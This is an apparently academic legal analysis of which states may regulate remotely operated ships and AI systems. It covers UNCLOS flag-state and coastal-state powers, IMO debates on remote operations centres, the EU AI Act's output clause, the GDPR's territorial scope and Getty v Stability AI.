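The functional reading is more convincing, because the narrow one would put every crewless ship in breach of UNCLOS, wherever its control centre was. If people ashore can't be the qualified master and officers that article 94 requires, a ship with nobody on board has no master. Halog and Margat do not go that far, since they object only to centres outside the flag state. In the talk *Remote Master and Autonomous Navigation*, Halog (2023) did answer that a remote operator was "currently not" a master under UNCLOS, but might become one. Halog gave practical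 reasons, such as delays in the connection and the operator's absence from the scene.

### Whether a flag state can control a ship run from abroad

The last part of the argument does not depend on the meaning of "crew". If article 94 covers the operator in Antwerp, Panama must still exercise its jurisdiction effectively, which Halog and Margat say requires enforcement as well as legislation. They rely on a 2015 advisory opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a flag state's measures must include ways to monitor and secure compliance. In practice this means inspecting the centre, investigating accidents there and punishing misconduct. Under *Lotus*, Panama may do none of this in Belgium without Belgium's permission, and Halog and Margat consider control that depends on such permission ineffective.

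Petrig had come close to the same conclusion in 2021, describing jurisdiction over such ships as "bifurcated". The flag state has full authority over the ship as an object. It can apply its law to a controller in a third country only in exceptional cases, and cannot enforce it there without that country's consent. Nationality seldom gives the flag state jurisdiction over the controller, because a few countries supply most of the world's ships' officers and their citizens work under many flags. The operator in the invented collision is Filipino, so Panama cannot claim jurisdiction over her as a citizen. Petrig asks whether states should grant their flag only if the master works on their territory, and argues that the genuine link needs real content to mean anything for crewless ships.

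A flag state can have effective control of a ship even if it cannot enforce its law abroad. Ordinary shipping already depends on people whom the flag state cannot reach. Saint Vincent had no power to search the offices of the *Saiga*'s foreign owner and manager, but other states still had to recognise the ship's flag.

Halog and Margat answer this comparison by pointing out that on an ordinary ship the people who steer are on board, under the flag state's jurisdiction, while the company's office handles administration. When a ship is run from a remote operations centre, the people who steer work in the centre. They add that an ordinary ship can sail home for inspection, whereas a building cannot. This point is weaker, since many ships under Panama's or Liberia's flag rarely visit those countries. The difference in where the steering is done is real, and it is the best reason for treating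 a centre more strictly than a manager's office.

Even so, Panama has power over the ship. It can make access to the centre a condition of the ship's certificate and withdraw the certificate if anyone refuses entry. Port states could then detain the ship. Halog and Margat reply that this requires another state's help and is not an exercise of jurisdiction over the centre. But article 94 requires control over ships, and a state that can stop a ship from trading has some control over it.

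This power works well for slow problems, such as poor training or missing records, but badly in an emergency. If Panama learns while the ship is in mid-ocean that the staff in Antwerp are unfit for duty, withdrawing a certificate does not put anyone else at the controls. Panama needs a backup centre or a host state that will act at once.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower rule than the one Halog and Margat propose. It would say that a flag state should not accept a centre abroad until it has an arrangement with the host state. Parlov comes close to this, writing that a flag state cannot always exercise effective control unless the centre is on its territory or it has a special agreement with the host state. Ringbom concludes that remote operation from another country does not rule out autonomous ships but imposes new restraints on how states regulate them. *Navigating uncharted waters*,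 an article in *Marine Policy*, advised flag states to be cautious about registering ships run from abroad until IMO had adopted the MASS Code and states had amended the relevant conventions. IMO has since adopted the Code, but the binding amendments are years away.

### Agreements and delegation

An agreement between Panama and Belgium could take two forms. In the first, Belgium would consent to Panamanian officials entering the centre and applying Panamanian law there on matters concerning the ship. Halog and Margat object that Belgium could still withdraw its consent. Doing so would breach the agreement, but Panama would be left with a legal claim against Belgium and no access to the control room. Any treaty that lets one state's officials work in another carries this risk, and states accept it elsewhere, so it seems a reason to draft the agreement carefully rather than to ban the arrangement.

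In the second form, Belgium would carry out Panama's duties for it, with Belgian inspectors surveying the centre and reporting to Panama. Ringbom compares this to how flag states already use classification societies. Belgium would be a stronger inspector than a private company because it has police and courts.

But the better Belgium does the work, the less Panama has left to do. If nobody is on board and a foreign government supervises everyone who runs the ship, Panama may provide little more than its registration. Halog and Margat think this could amount to a transfer of authority, leaving a genuine link that exists only on paper. Ringbom expects the flag state's role to weaken further if operation from other countries becomes common. Because Panama is ultimately responsible, it would at least need to be able to check Belgium's inspections and overrule them.

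Without an agreement, the host state has power but no duty to use it. Halog and Margat quote Coello as writing that the host state is better placed to enforce IMO's rules, but that article 94 does not oblige it to, because the ship does not fly its flag. Belgium could lawfully leave the centre alone as long as the centre broke no Belgian law. This is a serious gap in the case for the host state, because a regulator that can choose not to act is no substitute for one that must. An agreement could close the gap by obliging Belgium to inspect.

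### What governments have said

States have argued at IMO for several years about centres that operate ships from outside the flag state. In 2024, several delegations to IMO's Legal Committee doubted that a flag state could exercise effective control over a centre abroad. One said the host state's sovereignty would keep such a centre outside the flag state's effective jurisdiction, and another worried about access.

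The committee nevertheless supported a practical solution modelled on the International Safety Management Code, IMO's binding code for companies that run ships. The code requires a company to have a safety system and a certificate to prove it. Wherever the company has its offices, the flag state can issue the certificate itself or leave this to an organisation it recognises or to another government that is party to the treaty. If the same rules applied to remote ships, Panama could accept a centre in Antwerp based on an audit, without sending its own officials to Belgium.

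IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records that the committee regarded this as pragmatic and identified no legal obstacles to it. The committee also said that once centres operated outside the flag state, the two states would need arrangements to ensure effective oversight, so it did not treat certificates as enough by themselves. Halog and Margat object to the comparison because an audit shows that a company has good procedures but does not give the flag state any control over a person steering its ship.

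The joint working group of IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees heard the same worries in May 2024. One delegation said that a centre, unlike a ship, could not be an extension of the flag state's territory, so the limits of the flag state's jurisdiction might need a clear definition. Another recalled that disputes over jurisdiction had already caused problems for seafarers and wanted IMO to learn from them. The group saw no need to discuss the matter further because other IMO bodies had already discussed it at length.

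The Comité Maritime International, an international association of maritime lawyers, surveyed 12 states with a substantial share of the world's shipping tonnage and reported to IMO in April 2025. According to Halog and Margat's summary, some states saw no legal or practical obstacle to a centre outside the flag state. Others named problems with definitions, conflicting laws and enforcement, and one doubted that a flag state could meet its duties under articles 92 and 94. One state feared that leaving the flag state's duties to others would reduce them to "notional rather than actual control". Halog and Margat take the survey as support for their view, but the states were divided, and the answers from those that saw no obstacle count against a ban.

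The Legal Committee returned to autonomous ships in April 2026. According to LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's ship register, one speaker insisted that these ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag state, and that future rules should stay based on UNCLOS. The committee approved a revised plan of work but rejected as premature a proposal for a working group at its next session. Liberia's register has an interest in the outcome, because a rule that moved authority to host states would leave it with less to offer shipowners.

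The countries around the North Sea may settle the question among themselves first. *MoU on Maritime Autonomy* (2023), a memorandum on autonomous ships in the region, lists remote operations centres and jurisdiction among the issues on which its members want a joint approach where feasible. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Study on jurisdiction for Remote Operation Centres* names the signatories as Norway, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It also reports that the authority commissioned a short study from Parlov on ships run from outside the flag state. An agreement among the seven countries could cover a Norwegian ship run from Antwerp, but not a Panamanian one.

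### A rule based on the control centre

Stępień and Rivera León go further than inspection agreements. They doubt that the genuine link is still a suitable test for ships controlled from elsewhere, and suggest moving towards a "Remote Operations Centre rule", which would give jurisdiction to the state where the centre is located. They also mention the state where the company that owns the centre is registered, and agreements under which several states share enforcement. They only outline the suggestion and do not specify which of the flag state's powers would move.

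One reason supporters of this view give is the risk of an "autonomous flag of convenience", a register that attracts crewless ships by checking them lightly. If the state where the control room sits had jurisdiction, the owner could still choose an undemanding flag, but that state would apply its own standards to the people who run the ship. Owners might respond by moving the control room instead.

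The rule would work best for the conduct of operators. After the invented collision, Belgium could establish who was on duty, whether that person was tired or distracted, and how many other ships were on the screens. The rule would work less well for the ship itself, because Belgian officials in Antwerp cannot examine a hull in Singapore, and the steel, engines and rescue equipment do not change when a new centre takes over. The flag state would still have to certify the hull and equipment, so the rule could replace only part of the flag state's job.

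It can also be hard to say where the centre is. In 2023, Britain proposed a definition at IMO based on a centre's function rather than its location. Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska explain that under this approach a centre could be another ship, a portable cabin, a laptop or a mobile phone, and that several centres could operate a ship during one voyage. If an operator worked from a laptop on a train from Antwerp to Paris, the governing law would change at the border. A rule based on the centre's location would need to require a fixed address or ban operating from anywhere else.

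Even with fixed addresses, the cause of an accident can lie in an earlier shift. Suppose staff in Singapore entered a wrong setting and handed the ship to Antwerp an hour before it hit the Dutch boat. Under a rule based only on who was in control at the moment of impact, Belgium would have jurisdiction, although the mistake happened in Singapore. For criminal cases, the ordinary territorial principle works better here because each state can deal with the conduct on its own soil.

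The host state's laws may also conflict with the flag state's. Stępień and Rivera León expect regular overlap in cybersecurity and data protection, because a remote ship depends on a constant flow of data. For example, Panama might require the centre to hand over full recordings of its staff, while Belgian privacy law restricted those recordings. The company would probably obey Belgium, because Belgian officials can visit the centre.

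Finally, the rule assumes that the operator makes the decisions. Petrig distinguishes remote-controlled vessels, whose controller acts at the same time as the vessel, from "intelligent" ones that make their own decisions during the voyage. With intelligent vessels, the link between the person ashore and the harm is much weaker. An operator in Antwerp who supervises ten self-steering ships may not have touched the controls of the one that hit the fishing boat. Belgium can still ask whether she should have intervened, but the decision that caused the collision may have come from software written in the United States.

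### Who may prosecute the operator

Suppose the Panamanian ship hits the Dutch boat 50 nautical miles from the coast. The collision is outside any territorial sea, which extends at most 12 miles, but inside an exclusive economic zone. Article 97 of UNCLOS covers collisions on the high seas, and article 58 extends it to this zone.

Article 97 applies when a collision or other "incident of navigation" may make the master, or "any other person in the service of the ship", liable to criminal or disciplinary proceedings. Only the flag state and the person's state of nationality may bring such proceedings. Under the second paragraph, only the state that issued a professional certificate may withdraw it. Under the third, only the flag state's authorities may order the arrest or detention of the ship, even for an investigation.

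Panama, as the flag state, may therefore prosecute the operator, and the Philippines may do so because she is its citizen. If article 97 covers her, the Netherlands may not prosecute, even though the victim died on a Dutch boat. States wanted this reversal of *Lotus*. It is harder to say whether article 97 also bars Belgium, where she was sitting.

If she was the master, article 97 covers her explicitly, provided that a person ashore can be a master under UNCLOS. If she was a remote operator under someone else's command, the answer depends on whether she was "in the service of the ship". The ordinary meaning of those words suggests that she was, because they describe what a person does, not where the person is, and the article does not require anyone to be on board. In 2023, IMO's working group defined a remote operator as a qualified person "employed or engaged to operate" some or all of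 a ship's functions from a remote operations centre, as quoted in Bua (2023). Someone engaged to operate a ship is almost certainly in its service.

The article's purpose supports Belgian jurisdiction. States wanted to protect masters from arrest in whichever port they entered next, and to keep foreign criminal cases from delaying ships. Neither concern applies here. The operator works in Antwerp every day and knows that she is subject to Belgian law, and her trial would not delay the ship. A Belgian prosecutor could also argue that states would have used clearer words if they had meant to give up jurisdiction over acts committed on their own land. The drafters probably never considered remote operators, because in 1982 the people who steered ships were on board.

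The wording seems the stronger argument, since nothing in article 97 makes an exception for the state where the accused was standing. But no international court has ruled on the point. The two readings lead to very different results:

| State | If she is in the service of the ship | If she is not | Can its police arrest her in Antwerp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | May prosecute | May probably prosecute, since its ship was the instrument of the collision | No |
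| Philippines | May prosecute | May prosecute, if its law covers citizens' acts abroad | No |
| Belgium | Barred | May prosecute, since she acted on its territory | Yes |
| Netherlands | Barred | May prosecute, since the death occurred on a Dutch boat | No |

If article 97 covers the operator, Belgium is the only state able to arrest her but may not put her on trial. The two states that may try her would have to ask Belgium to extradite her, and if Belgium refused, perhaps nobody would try her.

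The result also creates a problem for both sides of the argument over crews. Ringbom and Parlov's functional reading of "crew" strengthens Panama's authority over the operator under article 94, but if applied consistently to article 97, it would also bar Belgium from prosecuting. Halog and Margat's narrow reading would let Belgium prosecute, but it would also remove the operator's protection against a Dutch prosecution. Neither reading fully supports the view that the host state alone should govern.

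Belgium would keep other powers in either case. Article 97 covers only criminal and disciplinary proceedings over the collision, so Belgium could still inspect the centre, enforce Belgian workplace rules and gather evidence for Panama, and a Belgian court could hear a claim for compensation. But the article's third paragraph may limit what Belgium can do to the ship. If a Belgian magistrate ordered the centre to stop the ship in mid-ocean during the investigation, the order would amount to detaining a foreign ship without boarding it. Article 97 appears to forbid that, with good reason, since a host state with that power could halt any foreign ship operated from a centre on its territory.

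Article 97 would not apply within the territorial sea, where the coastal state would have a territorial claim of its own. But its police could board the ship and find nobody aboard. Stępień and Rivera León suggest that future treaties could treat staff ashore as if they were in the coastal state's waters, and require other states to extradite and assist. The coastal state would then have a clear right to prosecute, but it would still need Belgium to hand over the operator.

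### The same problem on the road

Governments have been less willing to accept foreign operators of cars. In February 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the British government on law reform, recommended prohibiting remote driving from overseas until suitable international agreements were in place. It reasoned that British authorities would have difficulty enforcing the law against a driver abroad. This is close to Halog and Margat's conclusion about ships, except that the state where the vehicle is would impose the ban. A car that stays in Britain needs permission from only one country, so Britain can insist that the driver be there too, whereas a cargo ship that visits a dozen countries could not keep a separate control centre in each.

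Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025 as a five-year trial. The ordinance requires approval for the area in which the cars operate, so German authorities can examine the arrangement before driving begins, much as a flag state does under the MASS Code.

At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of the staff who assist the company's robotaxis work in the Philippines. Waymo says these workers do not drive the cars. By its account, a car sends a request for help when it meets a confusing situation, and a worker answers, but the software continues to control the car. Senator Ed Markey objected that people overseas were influencing vehicles on American roads.

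On Waymo's account, a worker in the Philippines is more like an adviser than a ship's master, so a rule based on the driver's location would not cover the arrangement. The Philippines could inspect the office, but it has no reason to know Phoenix's traffic rules or to care much about accidents there. American regulators cannot enter the office, but they have far more power over Waymo than Panama has over a contractor in Antwerp, because the company, the cars and the permits are all in the United States.

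## The view that the state where the effects are felt should govern

Supporters of the effects view hold that the state where an AI system does harm, or where people rely on its results, should make the rules, even if the operator, the computers and the company are all elsewhere. For example, Waymo has remote workers in the Philippines whose mistakes could injure people in Phoenix.

The main argument for this view is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in how it is regulated. Panama collects fees for registering the ship in the invented collision and Belgium gains jobs from the control room, but Dutch fishermen run the risk of being hit. They vote in the Netherlands and can lobby Dutch ministers. They have no such influence over the governments of Panama and Belgium, which profit from the traffic and have less reason to be strict with it.

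A further practical argument is that a rule based on where the harm happens is harder to escape. An owner can change a ship's flag between voyages, a manager can move a control room to a cheaper city, and a software company can shift its computing to another continent in minutes, but nobody can move the fishing ground. The victims, wreckage and witnesses are also usually in the state where the harm happened.

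The difficulty with this view is that a state that has to wait for harm to occur can punish it but not prevent it. States get round this by applying their law to an earlier event that makes the harm possible, such as a ship's entry into their waters or the sale of a product to their residents. The law of the sea tightly limits what a state may demand of ships that enter its waters, whereas EU law relies heavily on conditions on sale and use.

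### What a coastal state may demand of a passing ship

A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, but UNCLOS gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross without permission as long as they do not harm the state's peace, good order or security. Article 19 lists activities that make passage non-innocent, including weapons exercises, fishing and spying. Having no crew is not on the list, so a coastal state cannot turn a ship away for being uncrewed alone.

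Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a risk that a crewless ship's sensors and data links might gather information that matters to the coastal state's security, or disturb its communications, without anyone intending it. Two items on the article 19 list cover these acts only if they are "aimed at" collecting the information or interfering with the systems. A camera used to look out for other ships may film a naval base, but that filming is not aimed at collecting information about the base. The coastal state could still rely on the general test of harm to its security, which does not depend on intent.

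A ship that loses its connection raises another problem, because passage must be continuous. Article 18 allows a ship to stop only as part of ordinary navigation, because of force majeure or distress, or to help others in danger. The MASS Code provides for a "fallback state", a planned condition that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. If the plan is to stop and wait, a broken satellite link could leave a large cargo ship motionless in Dutch waters. The Netherlands would probably have to accept one such stop as distress, but it could reasonably be stricter with a ship that stopped every week.

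When passage is not innocent, the coastal state may stop the ship, inspect it, turn it away or take it into port. Stępień and Rivera León stress that breaking a local rule does not automatically make passage non-innocent. If a ship strays from a traffic lane, the coastal state can order it to comply but usually cannot order it to leave. A crewless ship has nobody aboard to receive the order, so the authorities would have to deal with the control centre. They might, for example, tell its staff to cooperate in the ship's arrest or risk damage to the ship.

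Article 21 lists what the coastal state may regulate in advance, including traffic, safety of navigation, pollution, fishing and customs. Ships in passage must obey these rules. Supporters of the flag state rely on paragraph 2, which excludes design, construction, manning and equipment, except where the coastal state is giving effect to "generally accepted international rules or standards". The Netherlands could therefore impose a speed limit on the Panamanian ship off Rotterdam, but it could not require two people on the bridge.

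A coastal state could try to use that exception. The generally accepted international rules on preventing collisions require every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing. The Netherlands could argue that a ship with nobody on board has no look-out, so a ban on such ships only gives effect to the rules. Panama would answer that the rules do not specify where the person must be, and that SOLAS leaves the size of the crew to the flag state. Panama has the better argument on manning. But article 21 separately obliges ships in passage to follow the collision rules, so the Netherlands may at least demand that the ship's cameras and microphones provide a proper look-out.

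The MASS Code is still new and voluntary, so it does not yet help the Netherlands, though the binding version planned for 2032 would. Supporters of flag-state jurisdiction want a binding code for uniformity, but it would also give every coastal state design and manning standards that it could lawfully apply to passing ships.

The IMO resolution adopting the Code already gives coastal states a role. It urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of these ships, provided they are satisfied that a ship complies with the Code and with "any additional measures necessary" for safety in their own jurisdictions. Read literally, this lets the Netherlands judge for itself whether Panama's approval was sound and add its own requirements. But a resolution cannot override a treaty, and the Code's preamble requires these ships to be used in conformity with UNCLOS. For ships in passage, the additional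 measures are limited to those article 21 allows, such as prescribed lanes or regular reports to traffic control.

A foreign ship has no general right to enter another state's ports, so the Netherlands could close Rotterdam to crewless ships, or admit them only if Dutch inspectors had approved the control centre. Few owners want a ship that may sail past the Netherlands but never dock there, so a state with a busy port has far more influence through conditions on entry than through any rule on passage.

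Coastal states have less power in international straits, where ships have a stronger right, called transit passage, which the states on either side may not impede. Stępień and Rivera León conclude that this leaves the flag state with the main responsibility. A crewless ship bound for Rotterdam from the Atlantic would normally use the Dover Strait, where Britain and France would have less power over it than the Netherlands would a few hours later.

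### The collision in Dutch waters

If the Panamanian ship hits the fishing boat 5 nautical miles off the Dutch coast, Article 97 does not apply, so the Netherlands may prosecute on ordinary territorial grounds.

Article 27 governs what the Dutch police may do on the cargo ship. Under it, a coastal state should not make arrests or investigate on a foreign ship in passage because of a crime committed on board during that passage. It may do so, however, if the consequences of the crime extend to it, if the crime disturbs its peace or the good order of its territorial sea, if the master or the flag state's consul asks for help, or if it needs to suppress drug trafficking.

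Since nobody was on the ship, it is doubtful that anyone committed a crime on board. If the operator's carelessness took place in Antwerp, article 27 does not restrict the Dutch police, and they may board. If the control room counts as part of the ship, the crime did take place on board, but the police may still board because a death on a Dutch boat is plainly a consequence that extends to the Netherlands.

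If staff in Singapore made the mistake earlier, for example by entering a wrong setting while the ship was still far out at sea, the manager's lawyers might also rely on paragraph 5. It bars steps on board over a crime committed before the ship entered the territorial sea, if the ship has come from a foreign port and is only passing through. That argument would probably fail, because manslaughter is not complete until somebody dies, and the fisherman died in Dutch waters.

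So article 27 gives this ship little protection. The main obstacle is still that the operator and her records are in Antwerp, where the Dutch police need Belgium's help.

If the ship sails on, the Dutch coastguard may chase it past the 12-mile limit, provided the chase begins in Dutch waters and is not interrupted. Article 111 requires the coastguard first to give a visual or sound signal from close enough to be seen or heard on board. The drafters had a crew in mind, and the article does not address signals to crewless ships. The sensible equivalent is a signal that the ship's cameras or microphones can pick up and pass to the control centre.

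Civil claims are easier to pursue, because article 28 lets the coastal state arrest the ship itself. The article also bars that state from stopping a passing ship in order to bring a claim against a person on board, which hardly matters when nobody is on board. What the Netherlands may do under both articles depends on where the ship is and where it has been:

| Situation of the ship | Police measures on board | Arrest of the ship for a civil claim |
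|---|---|---|
| Passing through without calling at a Dutch port | Subject to article 27 and its exceptions | Only for liabilities from this voyage through Dutch waters |
| In the territorial sea after leaving a Dutch port | Whatever Dutch law authorises | Any claim for which Dutch law allows arrest |
| In a Dutch port | Whatever Dutch law authorises | Any claim for which Dutch law allows arrest |

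The fisherman's family can therefore have the ship arrested even if it is only passing through. Owners usually free an arrested ship by posting security, which would give the family a fund to claim against without having to find the operator. Dutch law would probably also determine the compensation, since the law of the place where the damage occurs usually applies.

If the collision spilled fuel, the Netherlands could inspect the ship on clear suspicion of a pollution offence and, with enough evidence, detain it. UNCLOS defines pollution as the introduction of harmful substances "by man, directly or indirectly". Friedman doubts that this includes a spill caused by an autonomous ship, because of the words "by man", but "indirectly" easily covers a ship that people built, fuelled and sent to sea. Stępień and Rivera León raise the more serious worry that containing a spill usually requires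 people on board.

### The EU AI Act and output used in the Union

States have more freedom to regulate foreign software than foreign ships, because no treaty gives software a right of passage. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the companies that develop AI systems or models and put them on the market (providers) and on the people and organisations that use AI systems in their own activities (deployers). The strictest duties apply to systems classed as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants.

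Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers deployers in the EU and any provider that puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

The widest part of Article 2 of the EU AI Act is the clause that covers providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used in the EU. According to Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the clause is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. For instance, an employer in Rotterdam might send its job applications to a contractor in Brazil, which runs them through a high-risk system and returns a ranked list. Although the system never enters the EU market, the Act applies to the contractor as a deployer and to the company that built the system as a provider.

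The output clause covers AI systems, not models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) explains that if an AI agent, software that uses a model to act on someone's behalf, runs on another company's model, the agent and the model are regulated separately. If the Brazilian system runs on an American company's model, the output clause does not cover the American company as the model's provider. The Act's rules for models apply to that company only if it has put the model on the EU market.

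The word "used" in the EU AI Act is hard to apply to agents. The Act treats a system's decisions as outputs if they can influence physical or virtual surroundings. If an agent run from Brazil cancels a Dutch customer's hotel booking by mistake, the decision takes effect in the Netherlands, but nobody there has used it in the ordinary sense. A court would probably apply the Act if it looked to the Act's purpose of protecting people in the EU, but might not if it kept to the wording. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

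Article 2 also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, most research and testing before a system reaches the market, and personal use by private individuals. The Act would add little in the invented collision, because it leaves most AI in marine equipment, cars and aircraft to the EU's separate laws on those products.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act and to EU data protection law in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would postpone the duties for high-risk systems but keep the list of who is covered, including the output clause. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person. A foreign company that held only coded records might then fall outside data protection law, even though the rule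 on territorial reach would stay the same.

### Data protection follows people and not servers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an older and better-tested clause on territorial reach. Under article 3, the regulation applies to any organisation that handles personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the handling takes place elsewhere. It also applies to organisations with no EU establishment that handle data about people in the EU, if they offer those people goods or services or monitor their behaviour there.

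None of these tests depends on where a server or a file is. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Paris I, Gondolo argues that technical change repeatedly defeated earlier laws that relied on such facts, and that the GDPR avoids this by being based on the people involved. Citizenship and residence don't matter either. The targeting rule protects a Brazilian tourist in Amsterdam but not a Dutch citizen living in São Paulo.

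The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the establishment test broadly. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, a Spaniard wanted Google to remove certain search results. The American parent company ran the search engine, and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The judges held that EU law applied because the advertising paid for the search engine. An AI company with a sales office in Paris could come under the GDPR in the same way, even if all its engineers were in California.

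The monitoring test is less settled. In a case about Lusha Systems, a company that collects business contact details, the French data protection authority treated monitoring as profiling, which requires an attempt to predict something about a person. On that reading, merely gathering data fell outside the GDPR. French legislators responded by extending France's own law to foreign companies that aggregate data. An AI agent run from abroad that compiles a file on a Parisian from public web pages could therefore come under French law but not the GDPR. Clearview AI's English appeal also concerns the regulation's territorial scope (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR*).

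A law can protect people without giving them a court to sue in. Gondolo points out that individuals may sue under the GDPR only where the company has an establishment or where they habitually live. A Brazilian tourist has rights against an American company that targeted her in Amsterdam, but if the company has no establishment in the EU, the regulation gives her no court there to sue in. Gondolo proposes letting people sue in the country where the violation occurred, so that the power to adjudicate would match the power to prescribe.

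### Training beyond the reach of English law

An English copyright case had a different result because liability under the statute depended on where the copying took place. Getty Images, a large photograph agency, sued Stability AI in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model, and Stability accepted that it had used at least some. Little of the claim remained by the time of the High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

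Stability is an English company, so the English courts could hear a claim against it. But the copyright statute restricts copying in the UK, and Stability argued that the training took place on rented Amazon computers abroad. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can stay outside UK copyright law by training abroad. That is a fair reading of the statute, but the judge did not rule on the point or make a finding on where the training took place.

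Getty still had an argument based on the statute's ban on importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad that would have infringed copyright if made in the UK. It argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior, were such an article because people in the UK could download them.

Stability replied that an article had to be a physical object. The judge rejected this and held that an electronic copy in cloud storage could be an article. But she dismissed the import claim because the weights had never contained a copy of Getty's photographs. According to Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, she held that using infringing copies to make something does not turn the result into an infringing copy. The place where Stability had made the model was therefore not the reason Getty lost the claim.

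In December 2025, the High Court allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question that no court had considered for AI models, in its second judgment in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, the UK could act against training done abroad when the finished model is brought into the country. A company might still avoid the rule by keeping the model on foreign servers and letting British customers use it through a website, since it is hard to call that importing an article.

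Getty won part of its trade mark claim because Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a version of Getty's watermarks. The judge found a limited number of infringements. Some UK customers used the model through DreamStudio, a website that Stability hosted outside the UK. Foreign hosting did not defeat the claim, because trade mark law protects the public who see the mark. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against her findings on activity in the UK.

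Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to recital 106, this applies to any provider on the EU market, wherever the training took place. The EU makes the policy a condition of offering the model to Europeans, and does not claim that copying photographs in Texas infringes European copyright. This avoids the problem that defeated Getty's training claim.

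### One system under dozens of laws

Critics of the effects view point to the number of laws that can apply at once. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 laws, standards and guidelines, including some from the EU, several American states, China, Japan and South Korea, and finds that a single AI decision can breach several of them, with separate penalties. South Korea's Basic Act on AI, in force since January 2026, expressly covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea.

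Some of this overlap occurs even when everything happens in one state. Nannini and colleagues count eight sets of EU rules that providers of AI agents must consider alongside the AI Act. A Dutch company that uses a Dutch hiring agent on Dutch applicants has to comply with several of them, and giving one state sole jurisdiction would not remove that burden.

Overlapping national rules matter most where a system cannot change at the border. A ship cannot change its hull, which is why article 21(2) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars coastal states from setting their own design rules for foreign ships passing through their territorial sea. A software provider can usually switch off a feature in one country or show a warning only to users there, so it can comply with different national rules on how a system treats local users.

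A company trains a large model once, at great expense, and is unlikely to train another for each country. One state's rule on training data or pre-release testing therefore affects the model's users worldwide. Article 21(2) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea limits a similar problem for ships, since it generally bars coastal states from regulating the design and construction of foreign ships passing through their waters. The AI Act has no equivalent limit for model training. UK copyright law has a limit with a similar effect, since it does not apply to copying abroad.

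The comparison with ships also shows why states are reluctant to give up rules on training. Coastal states accept article 21(2) partly because IMO sets common standards for design and crew that these states may enforce. There are no comparable accepted rules for AI models. If every state had to leave the regulation of training to the state where it happened, a provider could train its model in a country with no rules, and the people exposed to the model would have no standard to rely on.

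### Output that travels further than its maker expected

A software company may not know where its product's results are used, whereas a ship's captain knows when the ship enters Dutch waters. Suppose a Brazilian developer sells a hiring system only to employers in Brazil. One of them uses it to rank candidates for a post at its Dutch subsidiary and sends the list to Rotterdam. Under the wording of article 2, the AI Act applies to the developer because the system's output is used in the Union.

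Recital 22 is narrower than the article because it refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", a condition the article leaves out. European courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions but not to rewrite clear ones, so the outcome depends on whether the judges think the article is clear. A contract term forbidding European use would be strong evidence for the developer under the recital's wording but almost no help under the article's.

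The recital's version is more sensible, because the EU wrote the clause to stop companies from evading the Act, and a developer that never meant its system for Europe is not evading it. Authorities must also consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set fines, but that only reduces the penalty and does not tell the developer in advance whether the Act applies.

Other laws deal with this better. Under the GDPR, a website does not count as an offer to people in the EU merely because they can open it. The company must also show signs of having them in mind, such as prices in a European currency or references to European customers. The English import rule applies only to an importer who knew, or had reason to believe, that the article was an infringing copy. The objection is a good reason to add an intention or foreseeability test to the output clause, but not to abandon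 the effects view.

### Rules made for people elsewhere

The democratic argument can also count against the effects view. When a company trains one model to meet EU law and sells it everywhere, people in Brazil and Kenya use a product shaped by legislators they did not elect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this influence of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". Kyrychenko and colleagues give the example of an American company that trains a model on a pirated Ukrainian website and then cannot sell its services in the EU.

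They overstate the law, however, when they write that foreign companies must comply with the EU's entire Code of Practice on general-purpose AI to enter the market. The Code is voluntary, and a company can meet the AI Act's binding duties in other ways. The Court of Justice has also accepted some limits on the worldwide effects of EU law. In a 2019 case between Google and the French data protection authority, it held that EU law required Google to remove search results only from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, though it did not forbid national authorities from ordering wider removal. A company can follow that rule in Europe without changing its service elsewhere, which it cannot do with a rule on training.

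Small states can write the same clauses as the EU but often can't make companies comply. A provider facing a demanding law in a country with few customers may block users there, whereas it will rarely abandon the whole EU market. The Netherlands also has unusual leverage over ships, because so many shipowners need to use the port of Rotterdam. An island state that ships pass but seldom visit has no such leverage, even though its fishermen run the same risk as the Dutch. Article 21(2) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also stops it from setting its own rules for the design and crew of passing ships.

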